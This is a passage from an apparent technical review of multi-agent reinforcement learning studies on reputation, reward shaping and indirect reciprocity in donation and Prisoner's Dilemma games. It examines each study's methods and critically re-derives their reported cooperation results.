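But the incentive can be strong even if the penalty is small at the end of training, just as a fine can deter people who never have to pay it. By the formula above, if an agent stays below the group average, one extra step of cleaning saves it future penalties worth more than 50 apples, even after discounting at the γ of 0.99 used in training. Agents may receive little intrinsic reward because they have learned to avoid these penalties. The nudge interpretation would be more convincing if cooperation continued after the designers removed the penalty and let the agents keep learning.

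### Reputation and introspection under uncertainty

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, come closer to separating the effect of reputation from that of an altered reward. They tested an imposed norm, Stern Judging, and the introspective reward from the 2021 study, both separately and together. Their agents were sometimes uncertain whether cooperation was in their own interest.

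Two players start with 4 coins each and choose whether to contribute them. The game multiplies the contributions by f and splits the total equally between the players. Contributing therefore costs a player 4 − 2f and gives its partner 2f. At f = 1.5, this is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. At f = 3.5, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, and at f = 0.5, contributing costs the player more than its partner gains. The norm therefore leaves reputations unchanged whenever the true multiplier is below 1.

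When ten tabular Q-learners knew the multiplier, they defected at f = 1.5 without reputations and cooperated once the norm was in place. They needed neither seeding nor an intrinsic reward. This conflicts with the 2021 result, and Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But reputation-based cooperation should be harder when the benefit is three times the cost than when it is five times the cost, as in 2021. Other differences may matter more, such as an exploration rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and training on four games at once.

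It is also unclear how far this counts as indirect reciprocity, because each pair of agents drawn from the population played 200 rounds in a row. A partner's label reflected its conduct towards another agent only in the first round. After that, the label reflected how the partner had just treated the agent itself, so the agent could use it to retaliate directly.

With the introspective reward alone, these Q-learners reached 51 percent cooperation at f = 1.5. The experimenters put 90 percent of the weight on the imagined encounter and sampled a new action for it. An agent's actual choice therefore had little effect on its reward, which may explain why cooperation was close to one half. The same may be true of the 2021 agents at α = 1.

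For the experiments with uncertainty, Orzan and colleagues used deep Q-networks and added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the multiplier that agents saw. At a true value of 1.5, about 40 percent of observations then lie above 2, where contributing would be profitable. Without seeded agents, cooperation was:

| True multiplier | Neither | Reputation | Introspective reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
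| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Each mechanism raised cooperation on its own. The introspective reward had the larger effect, and adding reputation to it made little difference. At f = 1.5, adding reputation raised cooperation from 45 to 49 percent, a small increase given the standard deviation of about 12 points between runs.

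Cooperation also rose at f = 0.5, where contributing leaves the pair worse off. The agents could barely tell the games apart, so anything that encouraged contributing in one game encouraged it in the others. Seeding had the same side effect. With reputation and 90 percent of agents seeded, cooperation at f = 0.5 reached 45 percent, and adding the introspective reward lowered it to 13 percent.

A rise in cooperation is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned what reputations are for. Without uncertainty, the deep Q-networks cooperated 78 percent of the time at f = 1.5 even without reputation or added reward. Orzan and colleagues suggest that training on many games in which contributing pays may have influenced how the networks played the game at f = 1.5.

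### Testing for discovery when the reward includes reputation

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) points out that when reputation alters the payoffs, it is hard to isolate what agents learn from reputational information. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could freeze all the policies after training, assign an agent a good or a bad reputation, and compare the rewards it receives from the game itself. If a good reputation increases those rewards by more than the agent gives up to maintain it, third parties are sustaining cooperation, whatever reward the agents were trained on. Otherwise, agents are cooperating for the sake of the added reward.

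A second test would phase out the added reward while learning continues. In LR2 this would mean gradually raising β to 1. If cooperation survived, that would show that the added reward had led agents to an equilibrium they could maintain without it, but not that they could have found that equilibrium unaided. None of these studies reports either test.

Agents would have difficulty passing these tests on LR2's grid. Each agent takes the same action towards all four neighbours, so it can punish one defector only by also refusing to cooperate with three cooperators, which would hurt its own reputation. A fairer test would let agents choose an action for each neighbour, so that they could learn to treat defectors differently from cooperators before the reward stopped penalising defection.

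## Reputation used to steer exploration and learning

A designer can use reputation to change how agents learn instead of rewarding them for having a good one. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes the evolution of cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes agents experiment more when their reputation is poor. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes agents give more weight to the earnings of neighbours with good reputations. Neither study changes the payoff matrix, but in their main experiments both change the reward that agents learn from. Both also put agents on a grid where they meet the same four neighbours every round, which can support some cooperation without any reputations.

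### Less exploration for agents in good standing

Li and colleagues place 40,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each takes the same action towards all four neighbours. An agent earns 1 from a cooperating neighbour if the agent also cooperates, and T (between 1 and 2) if it defects. It earns nothing from a defecting neighbour either way, so cooperating with a defector is no worse than defecting, unlike in the donation game. Agents see only their own previous action.

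Reputation R runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. Below 50, cooperating adds δ and defecting subtracts 1. From 50 upwards, cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts δ. With δ = 1 this is image scoring on a long scale, and a larger δ makes a bad reputation easier to repair and a good one easier to lose. The agent's exploration rate is then

ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh[η(R − R̄)/100]),

where R̄ is the neighbours' average reputation and η, between −1 and 1, sets the direction and strength of the effect. At η = 0 everyone explores at the baseline rate ε₀, which is usually 0.02. At η = 1 the formula gives these rates:

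| Agent's reputation | Neighbours' reputations | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | all 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | three at 100, one at 0 | 0.8% |
| any | same as the agent's | 2% |
| 0 | three at 0, one at 100 | 5% |
| 0 | all 100 | 39% |

The Q-learning update is the usual one, with a learning rate and a discount factor of 0.8, but the reward is not the game's payoff:

reward = (1 − θ) × payoff + θ × 4T × R/100.

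The main experiments use θ = 0.6. With this value and T = 1.6, a perfect reputation adds 3.84 per round, while defecting against four cooperators gains only 0.96 after weighting. An agent that always cooperates therefore ends up with a higher reward than one that always defects, whatever its neighbours do.

Cooperation rose when η was positive and fell when it was negative. It also rose when δ exceeded 1, and combining the two mechanisms raised it further. The weight on reputation, θ, had the largest effect. With η = 1 and δ = 3, cooperation was low at small θ, stayed near 60 percent over a wide range of temptation values at intermediate θ, and was almost universal at θ = 1. The effect of η shrank as θ grew.

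According to Li and colleagues, adaptive exploration helps because agents with good reputations rarely defect by accident, so they disturb the cooperation around them less, while agents with bad reputations try cooperating more often and can recover their standing. At this learning rate, one random defection could turn a cooperator into a defector, because an agent that defects among four cooperators receives 4T instead of 4 and moves its estimate four fifths of the way towards that outcome.

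However, the formula compares an agent's reputation with its neighbours' reputations, so agents inside a cluster where everyone has a reputation of 100 still explore at the baseline 2 percent. Only cooperators at the edge of a cluster, next to agents with worse reputations, explore less.

At θ = 0.6 and T = 1.5, the population settled into a near-checkerboard pattern rather than large clusters, and 87 percent of the neighbours of well-reputed cooperators were defectors with bad reputations. On a perfect checkerboard, cooperators earn nothing from the game and defectors earn 6 per round. After weighting, cooperators receive 3.6, all of it from reputation, and defectors receive 2.4. This is the opposite of indirect reciprocity, because all the help goes to the agents with the worst reputations.

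A perfect checkerboard would have 50 percent cooperation, but the observed level was 60 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to defectors that try cooperating, regain their reputations and then keep cooperating. Random actions alone could also explain it. A defector in this pattern explores up to 39 percent of the time, and half of its random actions are cooperative, so it cooperates almost 20 percent of the time even if it has learned to defect. That brings the average to about 60 percent.

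### Separating exploration from the added reward

In a control experiment, Li and colleagues set θ to 0, so agents learned from the environment reward alone. Positive η still raised cooperation, negative η still lowered it, and combining adaptive exploration with δ above 1 still worked better than either alone. Cooperation was much lower than when the reward included reputation, but this experiment is the study's clearest evidence that steering exploration affects cooperation independently of that reward.

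That effect could occur without learning, though. A rule that makes defectors act randomly more often, and cooperators less often, raises measured cooperation even if no agent's preferences change. Reversing the rule lowers it. To rule this out, the experimenters could count only the choices agents make when not exploring. Li and colleagues do report learned Q-values, but for runs with θ = 0.6.

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* provides the complementary experiment. It uses the same kind of grid, game and Q-table, keeps exploration fixed at 1 percent, and varies only the weight on reputation. Reputation moves by one point per action on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reward is

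(1 − β) × payoff/(4T) + β × R/100.

Cooperation rose steadily with β. At β = 1, where the game's payoff no longer counts, defectors survived only in scattered spots. The effect disappeared when the learning rate was extremely small or the discount factor was close to 1.

This changes the agents' incentives, although the payoff matrix stays the same and the paper describes the method as reward shaping that leaves the underlying game unchanged. At T = 1.05, defecting against four cooperators gains at most 0.048(1 − β) per round, while a perfect reputation is worth β. Permanent cooperation therefore beats permanent defection once β exceeds about 0.05, whatever the neighbours do. As with the intrinsic rewards in the previous section, agents can learn to cooperate even if no one responds to their reputation.

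### Weighing neighbours' payoffs by their reputations

Zhao and colleagues use a 100 × 100 grid and a donation game with cost c and benefit 1 + c, so a higher c makes cooperation harder. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1. Cooperating raises it by a fixed step, 0.1 by default, and defecting lowers it by the same amount. Each agent sees how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, cooperated in the last round.

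Reputation changes neither the learning rate (0.1) nor the exploration rate (0.01), and agents do not copy one another. It enters through the reward:

reward = (1 − r)π + rπ̄,

where r is the average reputation of the agent's four neighbours, π is the agent's own average payoff per game, and π̄ is the average of its neighbours' payoffs. Zhao and colleagues present this as a way of combining personal and social information, and conclude that reputation can promote cooperation "without directly incentivizing cooperative behavior". But they also acknowledge that it modifies the reward signal, and their own analysis shows how strong the resulting incentive is.

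Suppose an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. Its own average payoff falls by c. Each neighbour gains 1 + c in one of its four games, so π̄ rises by (1 + c)/4. The agent's reward therefore changes by

−(1 − r)c + r(1 + c)/4,

which is positive if r > 4c/(1 + 5c). The table compares this threshold with the results:

| Cost c | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Neighbours' average reputation needed | Outcome |
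|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 0.27 | full cooperation |
| 0.30 | 4.3 | 0.48 | full cooperation |
| 0.42 | 3.4 | 0.54 | full cooperation |
| 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.56 | about 80% cooperation or universal defection, depending on the run |

At higher costs, universal defection was the only outcome. When all four neighbours have perfect reputations, r equals 1 and the agent's reward no longer depends on its own payoff.

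The threshold also explains why cooperation spreads through clusters. An isolated cooperator has neighbours with low reputations, so its reward is mostly its own payoff and cooperating is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile inside a cluster, where neighbours have high reputations. Near the critical cost, cooperation first collapsed almost completely. In some runs a few clusters survived, and after about 100,000 steps they grew and merged until cooperators dominated. In other runs the clusters died out. Where cooperators came to dominate, agents had learned to prefer cooperating when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood had cooperated.

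This design is closer to indirect reciprocity than that of Li and colleagues. An agent's reputation changes its neighbours' rewards, not its own. A better reputation helps the agent by making each neighbour's reward depend more on the payoffs of those around that neighbour, including the agent. Good conduct therefore leads others to treat the agent better, but they do so because the designer changed their rewards, not because they have learned that helping agents in good standing benefits them.

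### What a fixed neighbourhood contributes

An agent on a grid meets the same neighbours repeatedly. If they cooperate less when they see less cooperation around them, an agent that defects earns less from them later, even without reputation or third parties. Several studies that leave out reputation show how much cooperation this can produce.

The closest control for Li and colleagues' experiment is *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025). Its agents play the same game, see the same information and have nearly the same learning parameters. On a full grid, cooperation was low but did not fall to zero as the temptation to defect rose. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to agents learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. The payoffs may also help, because an agent surrounded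 by defectors loses nothing by cooperating. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* also found low cooperation at β = 0.

The best comparison for the reputation-weighted reward is *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers that used the same grid, game, Q-table and learning parameters. With neither punishment nor reputation, its agents cooperated about 47 percent of the time at a cost of c = 0.1. The 2026 experiment reached full cooperation at that cost, but nearly half of that cooperation might have arisen without reputation.

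Other work shows that this baseline depends on what agents see. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied two learners who play the same donation game with each other every round. When each saw only its own last action, mutual cooperation was stable up to a cost of about 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32, the pair settled on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and above 0.32 they always defected. When each saw only its partner's last action, cooperation was unstable even at low costs.

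Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the number of neighbours on a grid from one to twelve at c = 0.1. Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours, where agents typically cooperated for 6 rounds and then defected for 15. It was negligible when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower, as expected if cooperation depends on how neighbours respond later. These agents saw how many neighbours had cooperated but not their own last action, which may be why they cooperated less than those in the 2024 punishment study.

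Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between too little information and too much. The failure with a single neighbour may have another cause. Each agent picked its neighbours at random from the agents nearby, so with one neighbour each, only about a quarter of the choices would be mutual. Most agents therefore could not reward or punish the agent whose conduct affected them.

This baseline cooperation does not depend on clusters. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns, and *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) also concludes that Q-learners do not rely on clusters to resist defectors. Growing clusters are not a sign that reputation is having an effect either, since clusters grew and merged in much the same way in the 2024 punishment study. Agents in that study also learned the same preference for cooperating when at least two of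 the five had cooperated. Punishment and the reputation-weighted reward both make cooperation more attractive in cooperative surroundings, which seems to be enough to produce the cluster growth and the learned preference.

The reputation-weighted reward appears to increase cooperation beyond what the fixed neighbourhood achieves alone. It produced full cooperation up to c = 0.42, above the cost at which even a fixed pair of learners stopped cooperating. But Zhao and colleagues do not measure this added effect directly. They note that setting the maximum reputation to 0 turns their model into ordinary Q-learning on a grid, but report no results for that case.

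Ren and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours between rounds when testing LR2. Neither main study did this, so it is unclear whether either mechanism would work among strangers.

### Good conduct built into the learning rule

Tying learning parameters to reputation can build in a preference for cooperation just as rewarding reputation does. Li and colleagues' rule preserves cooperation as a habit while disrupting defection, and this preference comes from the designer, as their control runs show. With θ = 0 and δ = 1, setting η to −1 is mathematically equivalent to keeping η at 1 and awarding reputation for defecting, because switching which action earns reputation reverses every difference in reputation. Cooperation fell in the runs with η = −1. The rule therefore favours whichever action the designer labels as good. A more neutral version could make agents explore more when they earn less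 than their neighbours.

In Zhao and colleagues' design, cooperation depends on the weight each agent's reward gives to other agents' payoffs. A constant weight above two thirds would make cooperation worthwhile at every cost up to 1, even without reputations. Reputation makes the weight conditional, so agents surrounded by defectors go back to pursuing their own payoff. This is a softened version of what a discriminator does, but the designers wrote it into the reward. Comparing the model with one that uses a constant weight equal to the average conditional weight would show how much reputation contributes.

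Both rules may still be reasonable models of people. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people rely more on social information that seems reliable, and Li and colleagues draw on evidence that observers judge people of high standing more strictly. The simulations show what follows if agents learn in these ways. But agents in both studies choose actions without observing anyone's reputation, so the simulations cannot show agents discovering how to treat others differently based on reputation.

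## One learner facing a fixed population: the reciprocity gradient

When every agent learns at once, it is hard to tell whether cooperation failed because the agents misjudged the value of a reputation or because a reputation had no value. Lin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training a single agent among fixed partners, most of which already respond to reputations. The agent receives only the environment reward. It learned to treat partners differently according to their reputations when trained with a method called the reciprocity gradient, but not when trained with three standard algorithms. However, the designers supply those partners in advance.

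### The influence attribution problem

In this version of the donation game, a donor chooses an amount a between 0 and 1. The donor loses c × a and the recipient gains b × a. The recipient then publishes a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor. An agent's reputation is an average of the signals about it, and some experiments give recent signals more weight. Most experiments set b = 10 and c = 1 and have one learner and two fixed partners.

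The learner has two small neural networks. Its action network takes a recipient's reputation as input and outputs how much to give. Its signal network takes the amount a donor gave and outputs what to publish about that donor. Some experiments train both networks, and others train one and set the other by hand.

Suppose the learner gives generously, the recipient publishes a good signal, and a third agent later gives the learner more. The third agent's generosity also changes its own reputation, which changes how others treat it and what they publish. Lin and colleagues call the task of tracing rewards back through all these paths the influence attribution problem. The paths multiply with every encounter, and most pass through decisions the learner did not make.

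### Building the gradient

A gradient measures how the learner's total payoff would change if its network parameters changed slightly. Let θ stand for the parameters of the action network. The learner i gives π_i(s_j) to an agent j with reputation s_j, and j gives π_j(s_i) to the learner. The learner's payoff over an episode is

R = Σ b × π_j(s_i) − Σ c × π_i(s_j),

where the first sum covers the encounters in which it receives and the second those in which it gives. Chance decides who meets whom, so θ affects R only through the amounts given.

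Part of the effect is local. With all reputations held constant, a change in θ that makes the learner give more lowers its payoff by c for each extra unit given. This term alone always favours giving less.

The benefit comes through the learner's reputation:

dπ_j(s_i)/dθ = ∂π_j/∂s_i × ds_i/dθ.

The first factor is how strongly j responds to the learner's reputation, and the second is how much the learner's parameters affect that reputation. For a single donation of amount a, which led to a signal σ, the second factor is

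∂s_i/∂σ × ∂σ/∂a × ∂a/∂θ.

From right to left, the parameters change the amount given, the amount changes the recipient's signal, and the signal changes the learner's reputation.

For example, suppose that each partner publishes a signal equal to the amount it received and gives an amount equal to the recipient's reputation. Suppose also that the latest signal makes up half of a reputation. If the learner gives 0.1 more, its payoff falls by 0.1 and its reputation rises by 0.05. The next partner to give to the learner then gives 0.05 more, which raises the learner's payoff by 0.5. If partners ignored reputations, ∂π_j/∂s_i would be zero and giving more would only lower the learner's payoff.

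Reputations also affect one another. If the learner's reputation improves, j gives it more, and the learner may then publish a better signal about j. The total effect of one reputation on another is

ds_j/ds_i = ∂s_j/∂s_i + Σ_k ∂s_j/∂s_k × ds_k/ds_i.

The first term is the effect within a single encounter. The sum adds the effects of every route through another agent k. Because ds_k/ds_i has the same form as the left-hand side, the formula covers chains of any length. The same formula applies to the signal network, except that a signal enters the chain through another agent's reputation instead of the learner's own.

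The program records every calculation in an episode, then works backwards through the record by automatic differentiation, the technique used to train ordinary neural networks. A single backward pass adds up the contributions from all the paths, so nobody has to list them.

This requires every response to be smooth, so Lin and colleagues replaced the tables that define norms with continuous functions. For Stern Judging, a donor that gives a to a recipient with reputation s receives the signal

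½ [1 + tanh(5(a − ½)) × tanh(5(s − ½))].

A full donation produces a signal of 0.99 if the recipient's reputation is perfect and 0.01 if it is the worst possible. If the recipient's reputation is exactly ½, the signal is ½ whatever the donor does, so the gradient through that signal is zero. To avoid this, some experiments start from the reputations of a population that already follows the norm, which average about 0.97. Others draw the initial reputations uniformly between 0 and 1.

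### A three-agent example

Lin and colleagues checked the calculation on an episode with three encounters, three untrained agents, b = 2 and c = 1. Every reputation started at 0.5. The encounters were as follows, with agent 0 as the learner:

| Donor and recipient | Amount given | Effect on agent 0's payoff | Signal about the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 gives to agent 2 | 0.5030 | −0.5030 | 0.3931 |
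| Agent 1 gives to agent 0 | 0.5591 | +1.1182 | 0.4655 |
| Agent 0 gives to agent 1 | 0.5002 | −0.5002 | not needed |

Agent 0's payoff is −0.5030 + 1.1182 − 0.5002 = 0.1150.

A change to one weight in agent 0's action network changes the first donation and therefore its cost. It also changes agent 2's signal, which agent 1 reads before deciding how much to give. Agent 1's donation then affects the signal that agent 0 publishes about it, and agent 0 reads that signal before the last donation. The weight also affects the last donation directly. The backward pass combined these effects into a gradient of 0.010034.

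To check this number, Lin and colleagues increased the weight by 0.0001, replayed the episode and divided the change in payoff by 0.0001. The result, 0.010133, was about 1 percent higher. Rounding can explain the gap. In single-precision arithmetic, the default in the software they used, payoffs near 0.115 can differ only in steps of about 0.0000075. Dividing by 0.0001 turns these into steps of about 0.000075 in the estimate, and the gap is little more than one such step.

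The example confirms that the program differentiates correctly through other agents' decisions, but it does not test learning because none of the networks had been trained.

### Modelling partners from their public behaviour

The gradient depends on how partners respond to reputations, which a learner would not normally know. In some of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the learner has access to the partners' true functions. In the others, it builds a model of each partner from public observations of the amounts given, the reputations at the time and the published signals. These surrogate models are small neural networks, one predicting what a partner will give and another what it will publish.

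Training alternates between real and simulated play. The learner first plays some real episodes and fits the surrogates to the observations. It then freezes the surrogates and replays the same sequence of meetings in simulation, with the surrogates in place of the partners. It follows the gradient of its simulated payoff for a number of updates before returning to real play. Replaying the meetings introduces no bias because who meets whom does not depend on how anyone behaves.

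The method therefore needs no added reward, but it needs more knowledge of the game than Q-learning does. To simulate an episode, the learner must know the payoffs and how signals combine into reputations. It must also see enough of its partners' behaviour. A learner that has settled on one way of acting mostly sees how partners respond to that, so its surrogates may be wrong about how partners would respond to anything else.

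### One conditional cooperator and one defector

In the main experiment, the learner trained both networks from random starting values. One of its partners never gave anything. The other, which Lin and colleagues call HybridCoop, responded to its own reputation as well as the recipient's. By its formula, it gives 0.99 if both reputations are perfect, 0.5 if one is perfect and the other is the worst possible, and 0.01 if both are the worst possible.

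The learner can therefore get more from HybridCoop both by earning a good reputation and by publishing good signals about HybridCoop. Signals also help the learner decide whom to refuse, because it recognises the defector only by a low reputation, which its own signals help create.

The learner gives in half of its encounters and receives in the other half, and it meets each partner equally often. If it exchanges full donations with HybridCoop and gives the defector nothing, it earns (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 per encounter, which is the reference payoff. If it also gives the defector full donations, it earns 2.00, or 89 percent of the reference, as long as HybridCoop still gives in full.

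Lin and colleagues compared their method with three policy-gradient algorithms that have a critic. DPG is the simplest. DDPG also learns from stored experience, and TD3 adds further measures against errors in the critic. All of them trained against the same fixed partners:

| Method | Payoff per encounter | Share of reference | Runs in which both networks discriminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient, surrogate models | 2.225 | 99% | 20 of 20 |
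| Reciprocity gradient, true functions | 2.24 | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| DPG | 1.81 | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 1.55 | 69% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 1.54 | 69% | 0 of 10 |

With the reciprocity gradient, the amount given rose steeply with the recipient's reputation, and the signal rose with the amount the donor had given. The other algorithms learned constant-output policies. In the main comparison, the baselines trained on 625 real episodes and the reciprocity gradient on 1,000, but TD3 still earned only 1.57 when Lin and colleagues extended its training to 1,000 episodes.

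The success required some tuning. The signal network's learning rate was 100 times the action network's, because signals affect the learner's own payoff much more weakly. This changes how fast the signal network learns but not its objective.

The results also held in larger groups. In groups of 5 to 30 agents where about half of the partners were HybridCoops, average payoffs ranged from 1.90 to 2.32. In groups of 30, average payoffs rose from 0.80 when a fifth of the partners were HybridCoops to 3.59 when four fifths were, in line with how much help was available. Larger groups had more fixed partners but still only one learner.

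### Why the standard algorithms failed

The paper gives two accounts of what the baselines learned. The main text describes the action policies of TD3 and of LR2, the reputation-reward method from Ren and colleagues, as near-zero cooperation at every reputation, and explains this as a safe way to avoid the cost of giving. The appendix describes the policies of DPG, DDPG and TD3 as constant cooperation, with both networks outputting values close to 1.

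TD3's payoff of 1.54 could have come from always giving or from never giving. If the learner gave everyone the full amount, HybridCoop must have given it about 82 percent of the maximum in return. If the learner gave nothing, about 62 percent would be enough. In both cases the policies ignored reputations, but the failures differ. An agent that never gives has not learned that giving raises its payoff, while one that always gives has learned this but not whom to refuse.

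Other results suggest that the baselines often had the second problem. When both partners followed Simple Standing, the best policy was to give to everyone, so discrimination was unnecessary. When only the action network was trained, the reciprocity gradient earned 4.08 of a possible 4.5, while the baselines earned between 1.48 and 1.63. When both networks were trained, the baselines earned at most 0.55. According to the main text, all methods reached the reference in settings where a constant policy is best, but these figures contradict that. The baselines trained for only 15 rounds against Simple Standing, instead of 125, so they might have done better with longer training.

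Lin and colleagues conclude that the baselines lack an analytic path from an action, through the partners' responses, to the later reward. Their description of the baselines suggests another possible cause. When the learner gives, its critic and action network both receive the recipient's reputation, not the learner's own. This can stop a Q-learner from crediting a good deed with the better reputation that follows, as described in the second section.

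The problem may be less severe here. If the learner is the recipient in its next encounter, its signal network takes as input the donation it has just received, which does reflect its reputation. The learner could therefore assign some of the credit correctly, but a benefit that arrives several encounters later would be much harder to trace. A simple test would be to give the critic the learner's own reputation.

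The baselines also had no surrogate models of their partners. Lin and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the analytic gradient rather than from modelling partners, since the baselines' update rule cannot use the partners' functions directly. But a sample-based algorithm could train on extra episodes simulated with surrogates. Training DPG this way would show how much of the advantage comes from differentiating through the partners and how much from having a model of them.

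Learning from sampled rewards does not always lead to constant-output policies. The Q-learners of Chiva Gil and of Geng and colleagues, which could see their own reputation, learned to discriminate without a gradient through anyone else's decisions. An analytic gradient is therefore not necessary for learning to discriminate. However, those studies used tables with a few entries instead of neural networks with continuous inputs, so they do not show that TD3 would succeed with the same information.

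### Partners that follow Stern Judging

Learning to discriminate was harder when both partners followed Stern Judging. In this experiment the learner trained only its action network and signaled how much it had received. Initial reputations were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With access to the partners' true functions, the learner discriminated in all five runs and earned about 3.25 of a possible 4.5.

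With surrogate models, the basic method succeeded in only one of three runs. The learner soon gave generously to partners in good standing and stopped seeing how partners reacted to anything else. With a little random variation added to its donations, none of three runs succeeded.

Lin and colleagues then let the learner give random amounts for 100 episodes before training. They fitted the surrogates to these observations and froze them for the rest of the run. They also made the learner's later donations more variable and trained it for longer. With these changes, it learned to discriminate in seven of ten runs, earning an average payoff of 3.06 in those runs. In the other three, it learned a constant-output policy and earned about 2.22.

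The surrogates were accurate over single steps, with a maximum error of 0.012 on a grid of test inputs. But the simulated payoff was about 1.0 higher per encounter than the real one throughout training, though the gap did not grow. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap came from small errors accumulating over the roughly 50 encounters in each episode. The payoffs reported here come from real play.

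Permanent freezing works because the partners never change. A model of how they responded in the first 100 episodes is still correct at the end of training. If the partners were learning too, the model would soon be out of date, and the learner would have to keep exploring and refitting it.

Larger groups seem to make the task easier but remove the need to discriminate. With 5 to 30 agents, the learner earned 93 to 95 percent of the reference against partners that followed Stern Judging. Lin and colleagues report that it did so by giving to everyone. Almost all the partners had good reputations, so the learner had hardly anyone to refuse. A high payoff among discriminators therefore does not show that the learner itself discriminates. The same ambiguity lets unconditional cooperators spread unnoticed in evolutionary models.

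### When partners do not meet repeatedly

In most of these experiments the same agents met many times within an episode. A partner could therefore reward the learner for how it had treated that same partner, which is direct reciprocity. To limit this, Lin and colleagues ran further experiments in which each donor met each recipient only once per episode. Payoffs changed as follows:

| Networks trained and partners | Repeated meetings | One meeting per donor and recipient |
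|---|---|---|
| Action only, two Stern Judging partners | 73% | 73% |
| Action only, two Simple Standing partners | 91% | 70% |
| Signals only, a proud cooperator and a defector | 92% | 89% |
| Both, HybridCoop and a defector | 98% | 80% |

The proud cooperator gives generously when its own reputation is high and little when it is low, whatever the recipient's reputation.

When both networks had to learn, the loss came from the signal network, which ended up publishing the same value about everyone in all seven runs. The action network still discriminated in six of them. The three baselines earned 62 to 69 percent under the same conditions, so the reciprocity gradient remained ahead, but by a smaller margin.

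The collapse happens because publishing a signal about another agent doesn't reduce the publisher's reward, but usually does little to increase it either. If the learner praises HybridCoop and then meets it again, the praise can bring a larger donation. With fewer repeated meetings, more of the benefit has to come through other agents. Lin and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the signal network shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size. Relative to the gradient for the action network, it shrank by a factor of 14, so even a learning rate 100 times as high was no longer enough.

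This schedule still allows some direct reciprocity. The learner gives to each partner once and receives from each partner once, so a partner can repay an earlier donation. In a group of three, the reputation that this partner consults consists largely of signals from two agents, one of which is the partner itself. A strict test of indirect reciprocity would ensure that an agent never receives help from anyone it has previously helped.

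Larger groups also weaken the incentive to publish informative signals. If many agents rate a proud cooperator, each has little influence on its reputation. In a version with c = 5, the learner trained only its signal network against equal numbers of proud cooperators and defectors. It earned 1.20 per encounter in a group of 3 but 0.58 to 0.96 in groups of 5 to 30.

When signals do benefit the learner, the best ones may be uninformative. Some experiments used partners that gave in proportion to the recipient's reputation and published exactly how much they had received. With these partners, the learner published the highest possible signal about everyone, because inflating others' reputations led to more generosity overall. A norm that treats everyone as good can thus be a best response, although it would give defectors the same standing as cooperators.

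In the decentralised experiments of 2021, the judges' one-step updates could hardly capture how a verdict affected their own later payoffs. The reciprocity gradient can capture this effect, but when the effect is small, the learner has little incentive to judge well.

### Exploiting cooperative partners

Lin and colleagues also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents can only cooperate or defect. Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The learner's partners both followed Stern Judging.

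The learner earned an average of 3.62 per round, more than the 3 that mutual cooperation pays. Only defecting against a cooperator pays more than 3, so the learner must have done this in at least 31 percent of its rounds. Its partners averaged at most 2.07 in their rounds with it. Lin and colleagues explain that the learner occasionally defected against partners in good standing and collected the higher payoff before its reputation suffered.

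The same seems to have happened with one proud cooperator and one unconditional defector, where the learner earned 2.47 per round. Mutual cooperation with the first and mutual defection with the second would average 2.0. To earn 2.47, the learner must have exploited the proud cooperator in at least 47 percent of their rounds together. Lin and colleagues describe the learner as raising the proud cooperator's reputation to encourage it to cooperate, while refusing to subsidise the defector, but the payoffs imply that it often refused the proud cooperator too.

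This is a sensible response to a partner that looks only at its own reputation. Praise keeps such a partner generous, and helping it brings the learner nothing extra. In the donation game with the same two kinds of partner, the learner earned 2.34 per encounter when both networks were trained. An agent that gave everyone the full amount could earn at most 2.00, so the learner must have given less than a third of the full amount on average. That is closer to free-riding, although Lin and colleagues call it a constant-cooperation policy.

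The algorithm is designed to maximize the learner's payoff against a given set of partners, so exploiting them is not a failure. But it makes the learner's payoff a poor measure of cooperation. In a population of learners, the exploited partners would also adapt, and they might stop cooperating in response to the behavior that earned 3.62 against fixed partners.

### Best response versus emergence

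Lin and colleagues contrast their method with the 2021 remedies and say that it uses no seed agents. This is true in the narrow sense that they add no fixed agents to a population of learners, but every agent other than their single learner is fixed. The fixed discriminators of 2021 had to influence agents that were still learning. In Lin and colleagues' setup, the learner cannot change whether its partners respond to reputations, because each partner either does so from the first episode or never does.

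The partners also determine what the signals mean. Lin and colleagues point out that signals mean nothing to the learner at the start, since its networks begin with random values. But the partners already take a high value to mean good conduct. The learner has to discover this convention, whereas the agents in a self-play population would have to create one.

The paper's limitations section describes the method as a best-response learner and excludes settings where all agents learn at once. A table of experiments lists a condition with three identical learners and no fixed partners, but the May 2026 version reports no results for it. Lin lists the work as a preprint and gives no later version.

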